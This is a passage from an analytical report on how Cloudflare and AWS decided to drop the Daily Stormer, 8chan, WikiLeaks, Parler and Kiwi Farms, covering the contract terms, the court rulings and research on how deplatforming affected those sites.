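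It's hard to say how much the terminations reduced the two sites' audiences. Prince wrote in 2019 that the Daily Stormer's staff "bragged that they have more readers than ever", which is weak evidence because the staff had an interest in exaggerating. Casey Newton judged in Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* that the terminations pushed both sites out of the mainstream, but gave no figures. The Daily Stormer disappeared from the open web again in September 2019, though people could still reach it through Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity.

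### Neutrality or a published rule

Prince based his objection to his own power more on due process than on free speech, which he called a very American idea. He said in 2017 that due process means people can know the rules of a system they take part in, and decisions are public and not arbitrary. He concluded that legislators and courts, not companies, should decide what to restrict. Cloudflare's *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019), published that February, went further and said that due process for infrastructure services requires "rules set and adjudicated by external decision-makers". Prince dropped 8chan six months later without the law or court order that this standard required.

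However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the 2017 definition. A security company could publish a rule that it drops any site whose operators ignore reports of credible threats, then give notice, consider the reply and treat every customer alike. Its customers would know the rules and its decisions would not be arbitrary, so it would meet Prince's definition without being neutral. A clause reserving "sole discretion" is also a published rule, but it doesn't meet the definition because nobody can use it to predict what the company will do.

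Prince's argument for due process supports neutrality only if he is also right that a company lacks the political legitimacy to decide who may be online. Private companies routinely choose their customers, so this second claim is persuasive mainly when a refused customer has nowhere else to go. Prince gave conflicting evidence on whether customers have alternatives. In 2017 he warned that publishers might soon need one of a handful of giant networks, but in 2019 he told the Guardian that Cloudflare had lots of competitors. 8chan's three months offline suggest that alternatives existed but were fragile, which gives his claim some support but doesn't settle the matter.

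Another problem with waiting for outside rules is that, in the United States, the First Amendment prevents lawmakers from banning most hateful speech. Prince denied that the First Amendment explained his reluctance, and noted that most of Cloudflare's revenue came from other countries. He also accepted in the 8chan post that the law might need new remedies against lawless platforms, including some that would apply to infrastructure companies. He therefore always allowed that these companies might have to act, but thought somebody else should decide when.

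Neither termination met even the weaker standard of publishing a rule and following it. Cloudflare had no such rule in 2017. In 2019 Prince announced the rule and applied it in the same post, and he faulted 8chan for violating the spirit of the law, which has no text that customers can check. The staff of a small forum like Tidewater could learn from the post that moderation counts in their favour, but not how many ignored complaints would make them lawless or how closely someone would have to connect their site to an attack.

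Later practice hasn't made the rule much clearer. ADL's 2026 report *Keeping the Lights On* linked users of WatchPeopleDie, a forum for videos of real killings, to at least six attacks in about two years and found that Cloudflare still served the site. Those links don't prove that the forum inspired the attacks, but Prince's evidence about 8chan was also largely that suspects had posted there.

### Protection as a choice

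The ADL rejects the idea that Cloudflare merely passes traffic along, because Cloudflare's services keep extremist sites reachable and the sites' hosts often ignore complaints. In 2022, Newton wrote that Cloudflare's continued protection of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms arguably made the company complicit in what the forum's users did.

Prince had a serious answer to this. If Cloudflare withdraws its protection, he argued, criminals decide what stays online. The first people who asked him to drop the Daily Stormer were hackers who wanted to attack it, and when Cloudflare did drop it in 2017, attackers took it offline at once. But continuing protection also has a predictable result, which is harm to the people whom a site's users threaten. Neutrality is still a choice, but one reason to choose it is that a company can announce it in advance and apply it to everyone.

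The argument about vigilantes also applies to only some of the services Cloudflare supplied. It is hard to protect a site from attack without concealing its host, because attackers who know the server's real address can bypass the protection. But a company could refuse to make a neo-Nazi site's pages load faster without helping any attacker.

### What other complainants made of it

Within days of the 2017 removals, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that they set a dangerous precedent, as Morris (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is 'Dangerous' for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*. Prince worried mostly about governments. He imagined a repressive Middle Eastern state citing 8chan to demand that Cloudflare drop an LGBT group, arguing that promoting homosexuality was "lawless" there.

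Copyright holders soon used the precedent. ALS Scan, an adult entertainment publisher, was already suing Cloudflare over its service to pirate sites. Cloudflare maintained that it could end a customer's account but not remove anything from the internet. But Prince had told his staff that he decided to kick the Daily Stormer "off the Internet", and had written on the blog that any site that upset people would go down without a network like Cloudflare's. ALS Scan asked to question him under oath for a day. The judge allowed two hours, and only on Cloudflare's policy on terminating pirate sites, Complete Music Update reported.

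Cloudflare then asked the court to keep the Daily Stormer out of the trial altogether. It argued that the termination had nothing to do with copyright and that jurors would find the company guilty by association, according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Doesn't Want Daily Stormer Evidence at Piracy Trial*. Judge George Wu refused, as TorrentFreak reported in *Cloudflare Fails to Exclude Daily Stormer Evidence From Piracy Trial*. The two companies settled before a jury heard the case, so no jury decided whether dropping one customer creates a duty to drop another. Logically it shouldn't, since being able to act is different from being obliged to. But the episode made it much harder for Cloudflare to argue that its services had little effect on whether a site stayed up.

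The 8chan decision gave copyright holders a stronger argument for cutting off pirate sites. No pirate site had claimed that Prince was a secret supporter, as the Daily Stormer had, but many are lawless, and The Pirate Bay openly aims to break copyright law, as TorrentFreak noted in *Will Cloudflare Kicking 8chan Undermine Pirate Sites?*. Prince's test also required that a site had inspired tragic events, which excludes pirate sites, though copyright holders could leave that requirement out of their arguments. By 2022 the terminations had triggered "an ongoing wave of termination requests", TorrentFreak's Ernesto Van der Sar wrote in a passage that *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022) reproduces. Cloudflare declared that summer that it should not have the power to terminate security services, and blocked Kiwi Farms a few days later.

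## Amazon and Parler, 2021

A decade before AWS suspended the social network Parler, it removed WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the site moved to AWS after attackers flooded its Swedish host, Bahnhof, with traffic. *Amazon's Wikileaks takedown* (2010), a post on a Harvard blog, called the move the textbook response because AWS was one of the core services that could withstand a large attack.

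Amazon hosted WikiLeaks for a few days. On 30 November 2010, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, contacted Amazon after reading that it hosted the site. They asked, among other things, "Are there plans to take the site down?", according to CT Mirror's *Lieberman, Amazon and Wikileaks* (2010). Amazon called back the next morning to say that WikiLeaks was gone. No court had ordered the removal, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks* describes the staff's call only as a request for an explanation. In the same release, Lieberman called on WikiLeaks' other suppliers to follow Amazon's example.

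Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces a statement in which Amazon denied that the government or the attacks had prompted its decision. Amazon cited its terms, under which customers promise that they control all the rights to their content and that the content will not injure anyone. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reports WikiLeaks' response. The risk of injury was a serious ground, since the cables could expose people who had spoken to American diplomats. The point about rights was weaker, because US government documents have no copyright in the United States and the same objection would apply to any newspaper that stored leaked cables on AWS. Amazon acted within a day of a call from Lieberman's staff, which doesn't prove that they caused the removal but does give reason to doubt Amazon's denial.

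### Parler's last weeks on AWS

Much more is known about Parler's case than about WikiLeaks's because Parler went to court, while WikiLeaks went back to a Swedish host. The main record is Judge Barbara Rothstein's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington.

Parler opened in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter and signed up with AWS that June. In its guidelines, Parler said it preferred to keep removals "to the absolute minimum", and it moderated posts after publication instead of screening them. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts.

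AWS told the court that around the November 2020 election it began receiving reports of posts on Parler that incited violence. It said it raised the problem repeatedly and that Parler's responses were slow or inadequate. Parler (2021) disputed this in its reply brief, saying that AWS had flagged some posts in November and December and that Parler had investigated them and removed any that encouraged violence. According to Parler, AWS wrote in mid-December that it was "definitely in this journey with" Parler on abuse reports, and was also trying to sell Parler its database software, which would have made it harder for Parler to leave. Parler said that on 6 January AWS forwarded another complaint, heard about Parler's new procedure for urgent cases, and told Parler to consider the matter resolved.

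Both accounts could be true. AWS could have complained about individual posts for two months without ever telling Parler that it was in breach of contract or might lose its hosting. The events of the next few days were largely undisputed:

- On 6 January, Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol.
- On 8 January, Twitter banned Trump and users poured into Parler, which crashed for seven hours. It fell behind on about 26,000 posts that, by its own admission, "potentially encouraged violence".
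- On 9 January, a Saturday, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11.59 p.m. the next day. It wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with the terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety".
- During the night of 10 January, AWS switched Parler off.
- On 11 January, Parler sued.

Parler said it had cut the backlog to about 1,000 posts by the time AWS acted. It also said AWS officials told it on a final call that nothing it did would get its service back. If so, Parler could use the day's notice only to prepare for the shutdown.

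The order identifies AWS's witnesses only as Executive 1 and Executive 2, and doesn't reveal who made the decision. Parler blamed pressure from Amazon employees, some of whom had publicly demanded on 9 January that the company drop it. It also pointed to texts sent between 6 and 8 January, in which an AWS representative raised no concerns about moderation but repeatedly asked whether Trump was joining Parler. The texts don't show why AWS acted, since the representative may have been hoping to win more business.

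### The request for an injunction

Parler asked Rothstein for a preliminary injunction, an order that would make AWS restore the service until a full trial. A company seeking one normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of fairness between the two sides favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. In that part of the country, a company with a less certain case can also succeed if it raises serious questions and the hardship falls much more heavily on it than on its opponent.

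Rothstein ruled on 21 January, ten days after Parler sued and before either side had obtained the other's internal documents. Parler made three claims, under antitrust law, contract law and the law on interfering with someone's business. It made no free speech claim, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

In its antitrust claim, Parler alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. Parler's evidence was mostly timing. AWS had cooperated with the company for months, then dropped it just as Trump's supporters were leaving Twitter for Parler. Parler also alleged that AWS hosted similar posts on Twitter without punishing Twitter. But an AWS executive swore that AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed, although the companies had announced a hosting deal in December. AWS couldn't have suspended posts it didn't host. The executive also swore that,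 to their knowledge, AWS and Twitter had never discussed Parler.

Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight". The December deal gave AWS a commercial reason to favour Twitter, but the law requires an agreement between the companies, and a motive is not evidence of one. The motive may also have been weak. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post written with the law professor Eric Goldman, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani doubted that Twitter would ever be a large enough customer to influence AWS.

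### The 30-day cure period

Parler's contract claim rested on section 7.2(b)(i) of the customer agreement, which allowed either side to terminate for a material breach that "remains uncured for a period of 30 days" after notice. Parler said it first heard of a breach on 9 January and lost its service the next night.

Parler didn't deny that its users' posts had violated AWS's acceptable use policy. In 2021 the policy prohibited content that was "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable", and section 4.2 of the agreement made Parler responsible for its users' compliance. The dispute was therefore about how quickly AWS could act on the breach.

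Rothstein relied on the next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), which let AWS terminate immediately, with no cure period, whenever it had the right to suspend a customer under section 6. In the AWS agreement of 30 June 2020, whose wording matches what the judge quoted, section 6 let AWS suspend if it determined that the customer, "or any End User", was in breach. The clause did not require the breach to be material or AWS's determination to be reasonable.

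Under these clauses, AWS could terminate Parler's contract immediately over a single abusive post by any of Parler's 15 million users. The post put the user in breach, which gave AWS the right to suspend Parler, and the right to suspend gave AWS the right to terminate. AWS had these rights even if Parler deleted the post an hour later.

The cure period therefore gave customers almost no protection. Every material breach is also a breach, so AWS never had to use the slower route. The clause also did little to restrain customers, who could close their accounts at any time for any reason. AWS could also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, so even if Parler had been right about the cure period, AWS could have dropped Parler by about 8 February.

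Parler could have objected that this reading left the cure period with almost no effect, but according to Rothstein, it never acknowledged that 7.2(b)(ii) existed. Her conclusion seems right on the wording. Balasubramani accepted that AWS could suspend Parler at once, but thought the contract result was unfair because a company that agrees to a 30-day period should normally have to observe it. Goldman was less sympathetic, and thought that AWS's terms were standard for the industry and that Parler's mistake was relying on a single supplier for a service it could not operate without.

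### Whether AWS had suspended or terminated

AWS argued that the cure period applied only to termination, and that it had only suspended Parler's account.

Parler argued that the suspension was in fact a termination. It argued that Section 6 was headed "Temporary Suspension" and that nothing about AWS's conduct looked temporary. In the email announcing the suspension, AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it to other servers, but a customer who expected to return in a week would not need to move. Parler also cited the final call, in which AWS had reportedly ruled out any return.

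This was probably Parler's best argument on the facts, but Rothstein decided in a footnote that the distinction between suspension and termination was immaterial at that stage. The agreement allowed both in the same circumstances, so if Parler was in breach, AWS was entitled to do either, and she didn't have to decide which it had done.

The distinction could have mattered more for Parler's data. The agreement did not promise customers the usual 30 days to retrieve their content after a termination for cause. AWS's offer to preserve Parler's data went beyond what the contract required, and Parler then used the offer as evidence that AWS had broken the contract.

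### Interference, harm and the public interest

Parler's remaining claim was that AWS had deliberately interfered with its relationships with users. Under Washington state law, Parler had to show an improper purpose or improper means, and exercising a legal right in good faith is neither. Parler alleged that AWS had acted out of political hostility and a wish to help Twitter. Rothstein found only "the scantest speculation" of an improper purpose, and her conclusion that AWS was probably within its contractual rights left the claim with little support.

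Rothstein could have stopped there, but she considered the other requirements because of the gravity of the case. Parler said that it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that the harm might be irreparable but did not decide whether it was. Parler's admission that damages could compensate for much of the loss counted against it.

That admission was less damaging than it sounds, because section 11 of the agreement ruled out compensation for a customer's inability to use the services as a result of a suspension or termination. It excluded both direct and indirect damages and capped any remaining liability at 12 months' fees. These limits applied only as far as the law allowed, and might not have defeated the antitrust claim. But for a breach of contract, the agreement excluded the damages that supposedly made an injunction less necessary. Rothstein did not discuss section 11 in the order.

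In weighing the public interest, the judge relied heavily on the Capitol attack. She wrote that restoring Parler before it had a better moderation system would undoubtedly bring more violent posts, and she refused to make AWS host them. Her prediction was reasonable, although she didn't mention Parler's claim that it had already cleared most of the backlog. The link between Parler and the attack was less certain. AWS said that people had used Parler to organise the attack, and Parler replied that AWS was relying on journalists' speculation. Parler also said that none of the people whose arrests the media had reported by the time it sued had a Parler account. That was a small early sample, and nobody had tested either side's evidence.

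AWS had also invoked Section 230, the American law that protects online services from some lawsuits over content, but Rothstein didn't address it. She denied the injunction but didn't dismiss Parler's claims.

### After the ruling

Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued again in King County Superior Court in Seattle. AWS moved the new suit to federal court, but Rothstein granted Parler's request to send it back, The Chronicle reported. This left a county judge to interpret the contract, and that judge did not have to follow Rothstein's provisional view.

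She sealed that order to protect information about who owned Parler. Ownership probably came up because a federal court can usually hear a dispute under state law only if the two sides are citizens of different states, and a limited liability company like Parler counts as a citizen of every state where its owners are citizens. But badly redacted filings earlier in the case had already revealed that Rebekah and Jennifer Mercer, sisters and major conservative donors, controlled the company. A customer that sues its host may therefore have to disclose more about itself than it learns about the host's decision.

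Parler came back online on 15 February 2021, five weeks after the shutdown, on servers rented from SkySilk, a small Californian company. In January, when Parler appeared to have found a new host, Balasubramani had dismissed the warning of extinction as "hot air". That was a little harsh, since five weeks offline is a long time for a social network whose rivals were all still running, and Parler had told the court that the publicity was driving other suppliers away. But Parler returned much sooner than 8chan, which took three months.

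### Where Parler's users went

A large study tracked what Parler's users did after the site was deplatformed, whereas most claims about how deplatforming affects an audience rest on anecdotes or on boasts by the site concerned. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023), published in PNAS Nexus, used two panels of Americans who had agreed to let a company record their online activity, one on desktop computers and the other on phones. The panels had 112,705 members in total, and the researchers weighted the data to represent American users as a whole.

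The researchers found that other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, grew while Parler was down, and that total activity on fringe networks rose. The shutdown may not have caused these increases, because Twitter and Facebook had banned Trump in the same week and many people were changing networks anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, in which they measured how much the behaviour of active Parler users changed after the shutdown and subtracted the change in a comparison group over the same period. The result is an estimate of the shutdown's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

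The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe network on a given day by an estimated 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 15.9) and 15.9 points on phones (10.2 to 21.7). Users' total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall, because they had mostly replaced Parler with similar networks.

This is good evidence against the idea that removing one network shrinks the audience for networks of its kind. It is weaker evidence about AWS's decision. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time, so the figures, especially those for phones, reflect more than the loss of a host. AWS had also justified the suspension by citing an immediate danger to the public, but the researchers measured activity, not violence. A network that scattered for a few weeks after the riot might have been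 less useful for planning another one, even if its members read similar posts elsewhere, but the study can't show whether it was.

### Changes to AWS's terms

AWS has since rewritten both of the documents on which Rothstein relied.

| | January 2021 | Present terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited content** | Includes anything "otherwise objectionable" | Six narrower prohibitions, including encouraging violence |
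| **Suspension for breach** | AWS determines that there is any breach | AWS reasonably determines that there is a material breach |
| **Immediate termination for cause** | Whenever AWS may suspend | Only if the problem can't be remedied, or remains 30 days after suspension |
| **Damages** | Direct and indirect losses excluded | Indirect losses, lost profits and unavailability excluded |

The new AUP took effect on 1 July 2021, less than six months after the suspension. AWS removed the old policy's references to activities that might harm its "reputation" and to anything "otherwise objectionable". Controversial customers probably could not have been sure of complying with those terms.

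AWS later added a protection for customers to the termination clause. A copy of the AWS agreement dated 6 May 2022, 16 months after Parler went offline, still has the old wording. AWS's *UK G-Cloud 14 Framework Agreement*, a version for British public bodies from May 2024, has the new wording, which matches the clause in the current public agreement. Between those dates, the AWS change log lists two general revisions, on 20 January and 27 October 2023. One of them probably introduced the new wording, but AWS described both as making the agreement easier to read. It did not mention the new protection, and its only reference to termination concerned the timing of invoices.

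The Parler case may have prompted the AUP revision, since the timing fits, but AWS didn't link the two. The case is less likely to explain the change to the termination clause, because AWS had won with the old wording and kept it for well over a year. Large customers negotiating their own contracts may have wanted the same change, or AWS's lawyers may have reworded a clause that was hard to defend.

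### Parler under the present terms

If the events of January 2021 happened again under the present terms, Parler would almost certainly still go offline. The AUP bars customers from letting others "actively encourage violence". That describes many of the 26,000 posts, so AWS would not need to call them "otherwise objectionable". A backlog of that size is very likely a material breach, and AWS could reasonably reach that conclusion within a day. Parler might claim the two business days that the service terms now give customers to take down prohibited content, which would have run until Tuesday because the notice arrived on a Saturday. But AWS can skip the wait for illegal content, and it could argue that it objected to Parler's whole approach to moderation rather than to a list of posts.

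Parler's progress with the backlog would help its case more now than it did in 2021. The old terms let AWS act on any breach, however quickly the customer was fixing it. Under the current terms, AWS may consider a customer's moderation, so Parler could cite its removal of about 25,000 posts in two days. AWS would reply that a network with 15 million accounts and no screening would have another backlog within a week.

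The biggest change is that the reasoning in Rothstein's footnote would no longer hold. AWS can no longer terminate an account whenever it can suspend one, so a judge would have to decide which it had done. If AWS had told Parler that nothing could restore the account, Parler could argue that this was an immediate termination and make AWS prove that the breach could not be remedied. AWS might well lose on this point, because a company can delete posts and hire moderators.

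Winning it would bring Parler little. AWS could avoid the problem by suspending the account, giving 30 days' notice of termination without a reason, and leaving the service off until the notice ran out. The agreement doesn't require AWS to restore a suspended customer who has fixed the breach, whereas Google's terms do require this after an immediate suspension. Parler would, however, gain a contractual right to collect its data for 30 days after the contract ended, provided it had paid its bills, instead of having to rely on a promise in an email as it did in 2021.

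## Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, 2022

On 31 August 2022, Cloudflare published a policy that it would not withdraw its security services from a site because of the site's content. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members had spent a month harassing a Canadian streamer, Clara Sorrenti. When Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the block, he described it as a response to an emergency. He mentioned no breach of contract, whereas AWS had cited its contract to justify dropping Parler.

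### The forum and the campaign against it

Kiwi Farms opened in 2013. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) calls it the largest and longest-running harassment forum, and lists feminists and disabled, transgender and autistic people among its targets. Its owner, Joshua Moon, had already lost Google's advertising service, PayPal, the main card networks and hundreds of small hosting companies, but this had not affected the forum's overall activity. In July 2021 the registrar DreamHost dropped the forum's domain after a software developer whom users had harassed died by suicide. DreamHost gave Moon 14 days to find another registrar, and the forum stayed online.

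On 5 August 2022, someone sent police in London, Ontario, a false report that Sorrenti was planning killings. This tactic, known as swatting, is meant to bring armed officers to the victim's home. Motherboard reported that officers arrested Sorrenti, held her for 11 hours and spent eight hours searching for a gun that did not exist. She moved to a hotel, which her harassers also found, and then to Belfast. A journalist recounts in WNYC Studios' *The Worst Place on the Internet?* that forum members worked out her location from a doorknob visible in one of her videos. Within hours, someone was outside the building with a note purportedly from Kiwi Farms.

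Sorrenti launched the hashtag #dropkiwifarms on 22 August, aimed mainly at Cloudflare. Vu and colleagues collected 11,076 tweets that used it, from 3,886 accounts. Sorrenti posted only four tweets on the first day, so other people did most of the campaigning. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman with a history of transphobic remarks, was an unlikely ally. She called for the site's removal after someone swatted her too, according to UnHerd.

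### Security and hosting

Cloudflare's reply, *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, did not name Kiwi Farms. In it, Prince and Starzak returned to Prince's earlier argument about attackers, saying that removing hosted content takes it offline, but withdrawing protection silences a site only if criminals then attack it.

Prince and Starzak also argued that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more requests for it to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own explanations. Their policy was to follow American law, so they still allowed for terminations over matters such as sanctions or child abuse images.

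Their comparison with a telephone company suits a customer who says vile things to willing listeners. But Sorrenti complained that people were using the forum to find and frighten her, which is closer to making threatening calls, and few people would object if a telephone company disconnected a line for that. They also compared Cloudflare to a fire department, which does not let a house burn because the owner is a bad person. This comparison is even weaker, because a fire department is a public service and Cloudflare is a company with competitors.

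The ADL objects that the distinction between hosting a site and protecting it is less clear than Cloudflare suggests, because Cloudflare's servers store temporary copies of the pages they protect. That is true, but unlike the host, Cloudflare can't delete the original.

What Cloudflare did three days later is a more serious problem for the policy. It blocked Kiwi Farms and showed visitors a page saying so, rather than leaving the forum exposed to attackers. The block worked immediately and required no crime, so the policy's point about relying on criminals, probably its best, did not apply. In practice, though, a customer can escape a block by moving to another supplier. Kiwi Farms was soon available at a Russian address, as Engadget's *Cloudflare blocks trans harassment forum Kiwi Farms following escalation of 'targeted threats'* noted.

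### The reversal

In Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince wrote that threats against specific people had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". He said Cloudflare had spent two weeks alerting police in several jurisdictions to posts that looked criminal or put someone's life at risk. The police were investigating, but in his view the danger was growing faster than they could respond.

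Prince said the campaign caused the decision only indirectly, by making the forum's users feel attacked and act more aggressively. He also admitted that the block could make things worse if those users felt isolated and lashed out.

He cautioned against treating the decision as a precedent and said the 31 August policy still applied. He now thought it would have been appropriate to wait for legal process in every earlier case, including those of the Daily Stormer and 8chan.

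*Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* reproduces a statement in which Moon complained that Cloudflare had acted "without any discussion" and sent him only "a vague suspension notice". He also said that no police force had contacted him about a threat to life. Moon had an obvious interest in saying so, but Prince's post does not contradict him, since it describes contacts with police and none with the forum's owner. Prince had not said whether Cloudflare would lift the block if Moon removed the illegal posts and cooperated with the police, a question raised in the same blog post that reproduced Moon's statement.

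If a particular post put someone in danger, asking Moon to delete it might have been the fastest remedy. He might well have refused, but a refusal would have strengthened Cloudflare's case, and a one-hour deadline would have kept the delay short. Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates for dark web sites, was more patient in May 2023. After reviewing complaints about Kiwi Farms, it gave the forum three days to find another supplier, then postponed the decision when someone politely pointed out that only one other company issued such certificates. Harica's support staff had received threats in the meantime, so the company had at least as much reason as Cloudflare to act without talking to anyone.

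### What outsiders could check

Prince did not quote a threat, name a police force or say how many posts there were. Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, said that "really direct threats" and specific information about plans had been visible even on mainstream social media that weekend, according to Tech Newsday's *Cloudflare Explains why it Blocked Access to Kiwi Farms*. If so, blocking Kiwi Farms did not remove the posts on those platforms.

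Journalists had reported Sorrenti's arrest and the note in Belfast, so outsiders could confirm that she was in danger in August. But Prince's exception depended on the danger having changed sharply in the two days before the block, which outsiders could not confirm.

Vu and colleagues later scored the forum's posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic or threatening a text is. Among established members who kept posting after the block, average scores peaked two days after the Twitter campaign began and returned to normal a couple of days later. This fits Prince's claim that the campaign provoked the forum, but the peak came about ten days before he acted. The timing does not disprove the emergency, because a single credible threat among thousands of ordinary posts would hardly change an average, and the researchers collected only public posts.

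### Applying an emergency exception twice

An exception for emergencies can be consistent if the company states its conditions. Cloudflare already had one for disclosing customers' data. Its *Transparency Report H2 2022* explains that the company may give police a customer's details without a subpoena if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The police must assert that there is an emergency, and Cloudflare evaluates their request and asks them to obtain legal process when time permits.

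The block on Kiwi Farms had neither feature. Prince wrote that no mechanism existed for working with legal authorities quickly enough, so Cloudflare was deciding alone. But Cloudflare could have set its own conditions without waiting for governments. It could have required a specific threat against an identifiable person, an attempt to reach the site's operator, and a date for reviewing the block. If a Tidewater member posted a councillor's address at midnight and threatened to visit her armed, Cloudflare would then call Tidewater's staff, who could delete the post. Under the reasoning of 3 September, it might instead block the whole forum overnight without contacting them.

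By December, Cloudflare was describing its decision differently. In *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse*, Starzak grouped Kiwi Farms with the Daily Stormer and 8chan, saying that all three sites had inspired physical harm offline and that neither the police nor better-placed companies had dealt with that harm effectively. She did not require an imminent threat, so her reasoning, unlike Prince's, could justify cutting off a forum that inspired an attack last year but where nobody is currently threatening anyone.

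In the same post, Starzak wrote that Cloudflare tries to give customers notice of possible action, a chance to provide information, and reconsideration afterwards. Moon's account suggests he got little of this. More recently, ADL reported The American Futurist, a site set up by former members of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division. Cloudflare took action against the site and then restored service. Cloudflare may have had a good reason, such as new information from the site, but a reader of its published policies could not have predicted either decision.

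### Too late, or wrong to act

Some critics thought that Cloudflare should have acted long before September. In the Fortune article *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech*, Carpenter (2022) argued that anti-trans trolls had taken advantage of the company's generosity. ADL wrote that Cloudflare "finally" blocked the forum, and links at least three suicides to activity there. According to Axios' *Campaign pushes Cloudflare to drop trans hate site* (2022), some of the harassment campaigns lasted for years, and many aimed to convince victims that killing themselves was the only way to end the harassment. On that description, the forum had been a threat to life for much of its existence, and a test that requires a sudden escalation would miss this kind of continuing harm.

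Others objected to a company making the decision at all. Bicheno (2022) made this objection in the headline *Cloudflare takes the law into its own hands by blocking Kiwi Farms*. Vu and colleagues accept that Cloudflare had a contractual right to drop a customer. But they argue that under European human rights law, action against a whole community must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which requires a judge or another neutral person to examine the facts. Those standards mainly bind governments, so they are a stronger objection to a regulator's order than to a company's choice of customers. The block also inadvertently took down the website of a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company, which shows why someone should check such decisions.

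The two criticisms are compatible, because Cloudflare could have published a rule against sites that organise persistent harassment, warned Moon that Kiwi Farms was breaking it, and acted years earlier without having to claim an emergency.

### What the block did to the forum

Vu and colleagues, who presented their study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, had been copying Kiwi Farms' public posts for years. Their data covers the forum's whole history to the end of 2022 and includes 10.1 million posts by 59,160 users. They also collected 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and estimates of visits to six Kiwi Farms domains from the analytics company Similarweb. They checked these estimates against 19 million traffic records of their own and found that they were too low but followed the same trends (a correlation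 of 0.83).

Other suppliers followed Cloudflare, and the forum's activity changed with each departure:

| 2022 | Event | Effect on Kiwi Farms |
|---|---|---|
| **23 August** | A DDoS attack | Posts fall by about 35% and recover the next day |
| **3 September** | Cloudflare blocks the forum | Posts fall by about 20%; the Russian address still works |
| **5 September** | DDoS-Guard, its Russian replacement, withdraws | The Russian address fails and activity drops much further |
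| **18 September** | All addresses are down | About a week with no posts |
| **27 September** | Moon restores the forum | It runs stably for about a month |
| **23 October** | Zayo, a major network operator, blocks its traffic | Another week with no posts |
| **30 October** | Moon restores it again | It is mostly stable, at about half its former activity |

Cloudflare's decision had a fairly small direct effect. It also brought the forum publicity, and Google searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold and visits by about half. The larger losses came after several companies had stopped serving the forum and Moon was running out of replacements. Even then, the two long outages totaled only about 15 days, less than Parler or 8chan had spent offline, although neither faced such a sustained effort by so many companies. Moon built his own filter against attacks, moved the forum to a hosting company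 he had founded, and sent its traffic through other networks.

To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared daily activity before and after 3 September, using data from July to December. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the days by activity, to see whether days in one period tended to rank lower. They expressed the size of the difference as Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. For daily posts it was −0.89, which means that a random day from the later period would have fewer posts than a random day from the earlier one roughly 19 times out of 20. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change, so a general loss of interest in such forums is an unlikely explanation. But the method can't separate Cloudflare's effect from that of the companies that left afterwards.

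Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual members left, compared with about half of the core members (the 9% who had written 80% of the posts). These percentages call for more caution than the study's daily counts because they include everyone who had posted since 2013. The two groups' 57,589 members and the 1,571 usernames that first appeared after the block add up to 59,160, the total for the forum's whole history. Someone who posted twice in 2015 and then lost interest would therefore count among the 87%. The daily counts avoid this problem and support the finding that activity roughly halved.

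Core members who stayed wrote almost as much as before, about 3 posts a day instead of 3.5. Many users moved to Telegram during the outages and came back when the forum did. Newcomers were more hostile at first, and their posts scored two to two and a half times higher for toxicity in the two weeks after the block. This gives some support to Prince's worry about inflaming the situation. The campaigners lost interest, and their tweets had almost stopped within weeks. Sorrenti declared the forum dead and moved on.

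Unlike the Parler study, this one tracked a site rather than its users, so it can't show whether people who left Kiwi Farms stopped harassing anyone. It also lacked data on offline harassment, so it can't show whether the block made Sorrenti safer. Making her safer was closer to Prince's stated aim than closing the forum was.

Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off suppliers is unlikely to suppress a forum like Kiwi Farms unless the people who maintain it are arrested, restrained or deterred. Arresting Moon might not have been possible, because he had publicly denounced swatting and other crimes. They expect a series of court orders to work even less well, because a government would take months to do what these companies did in days.

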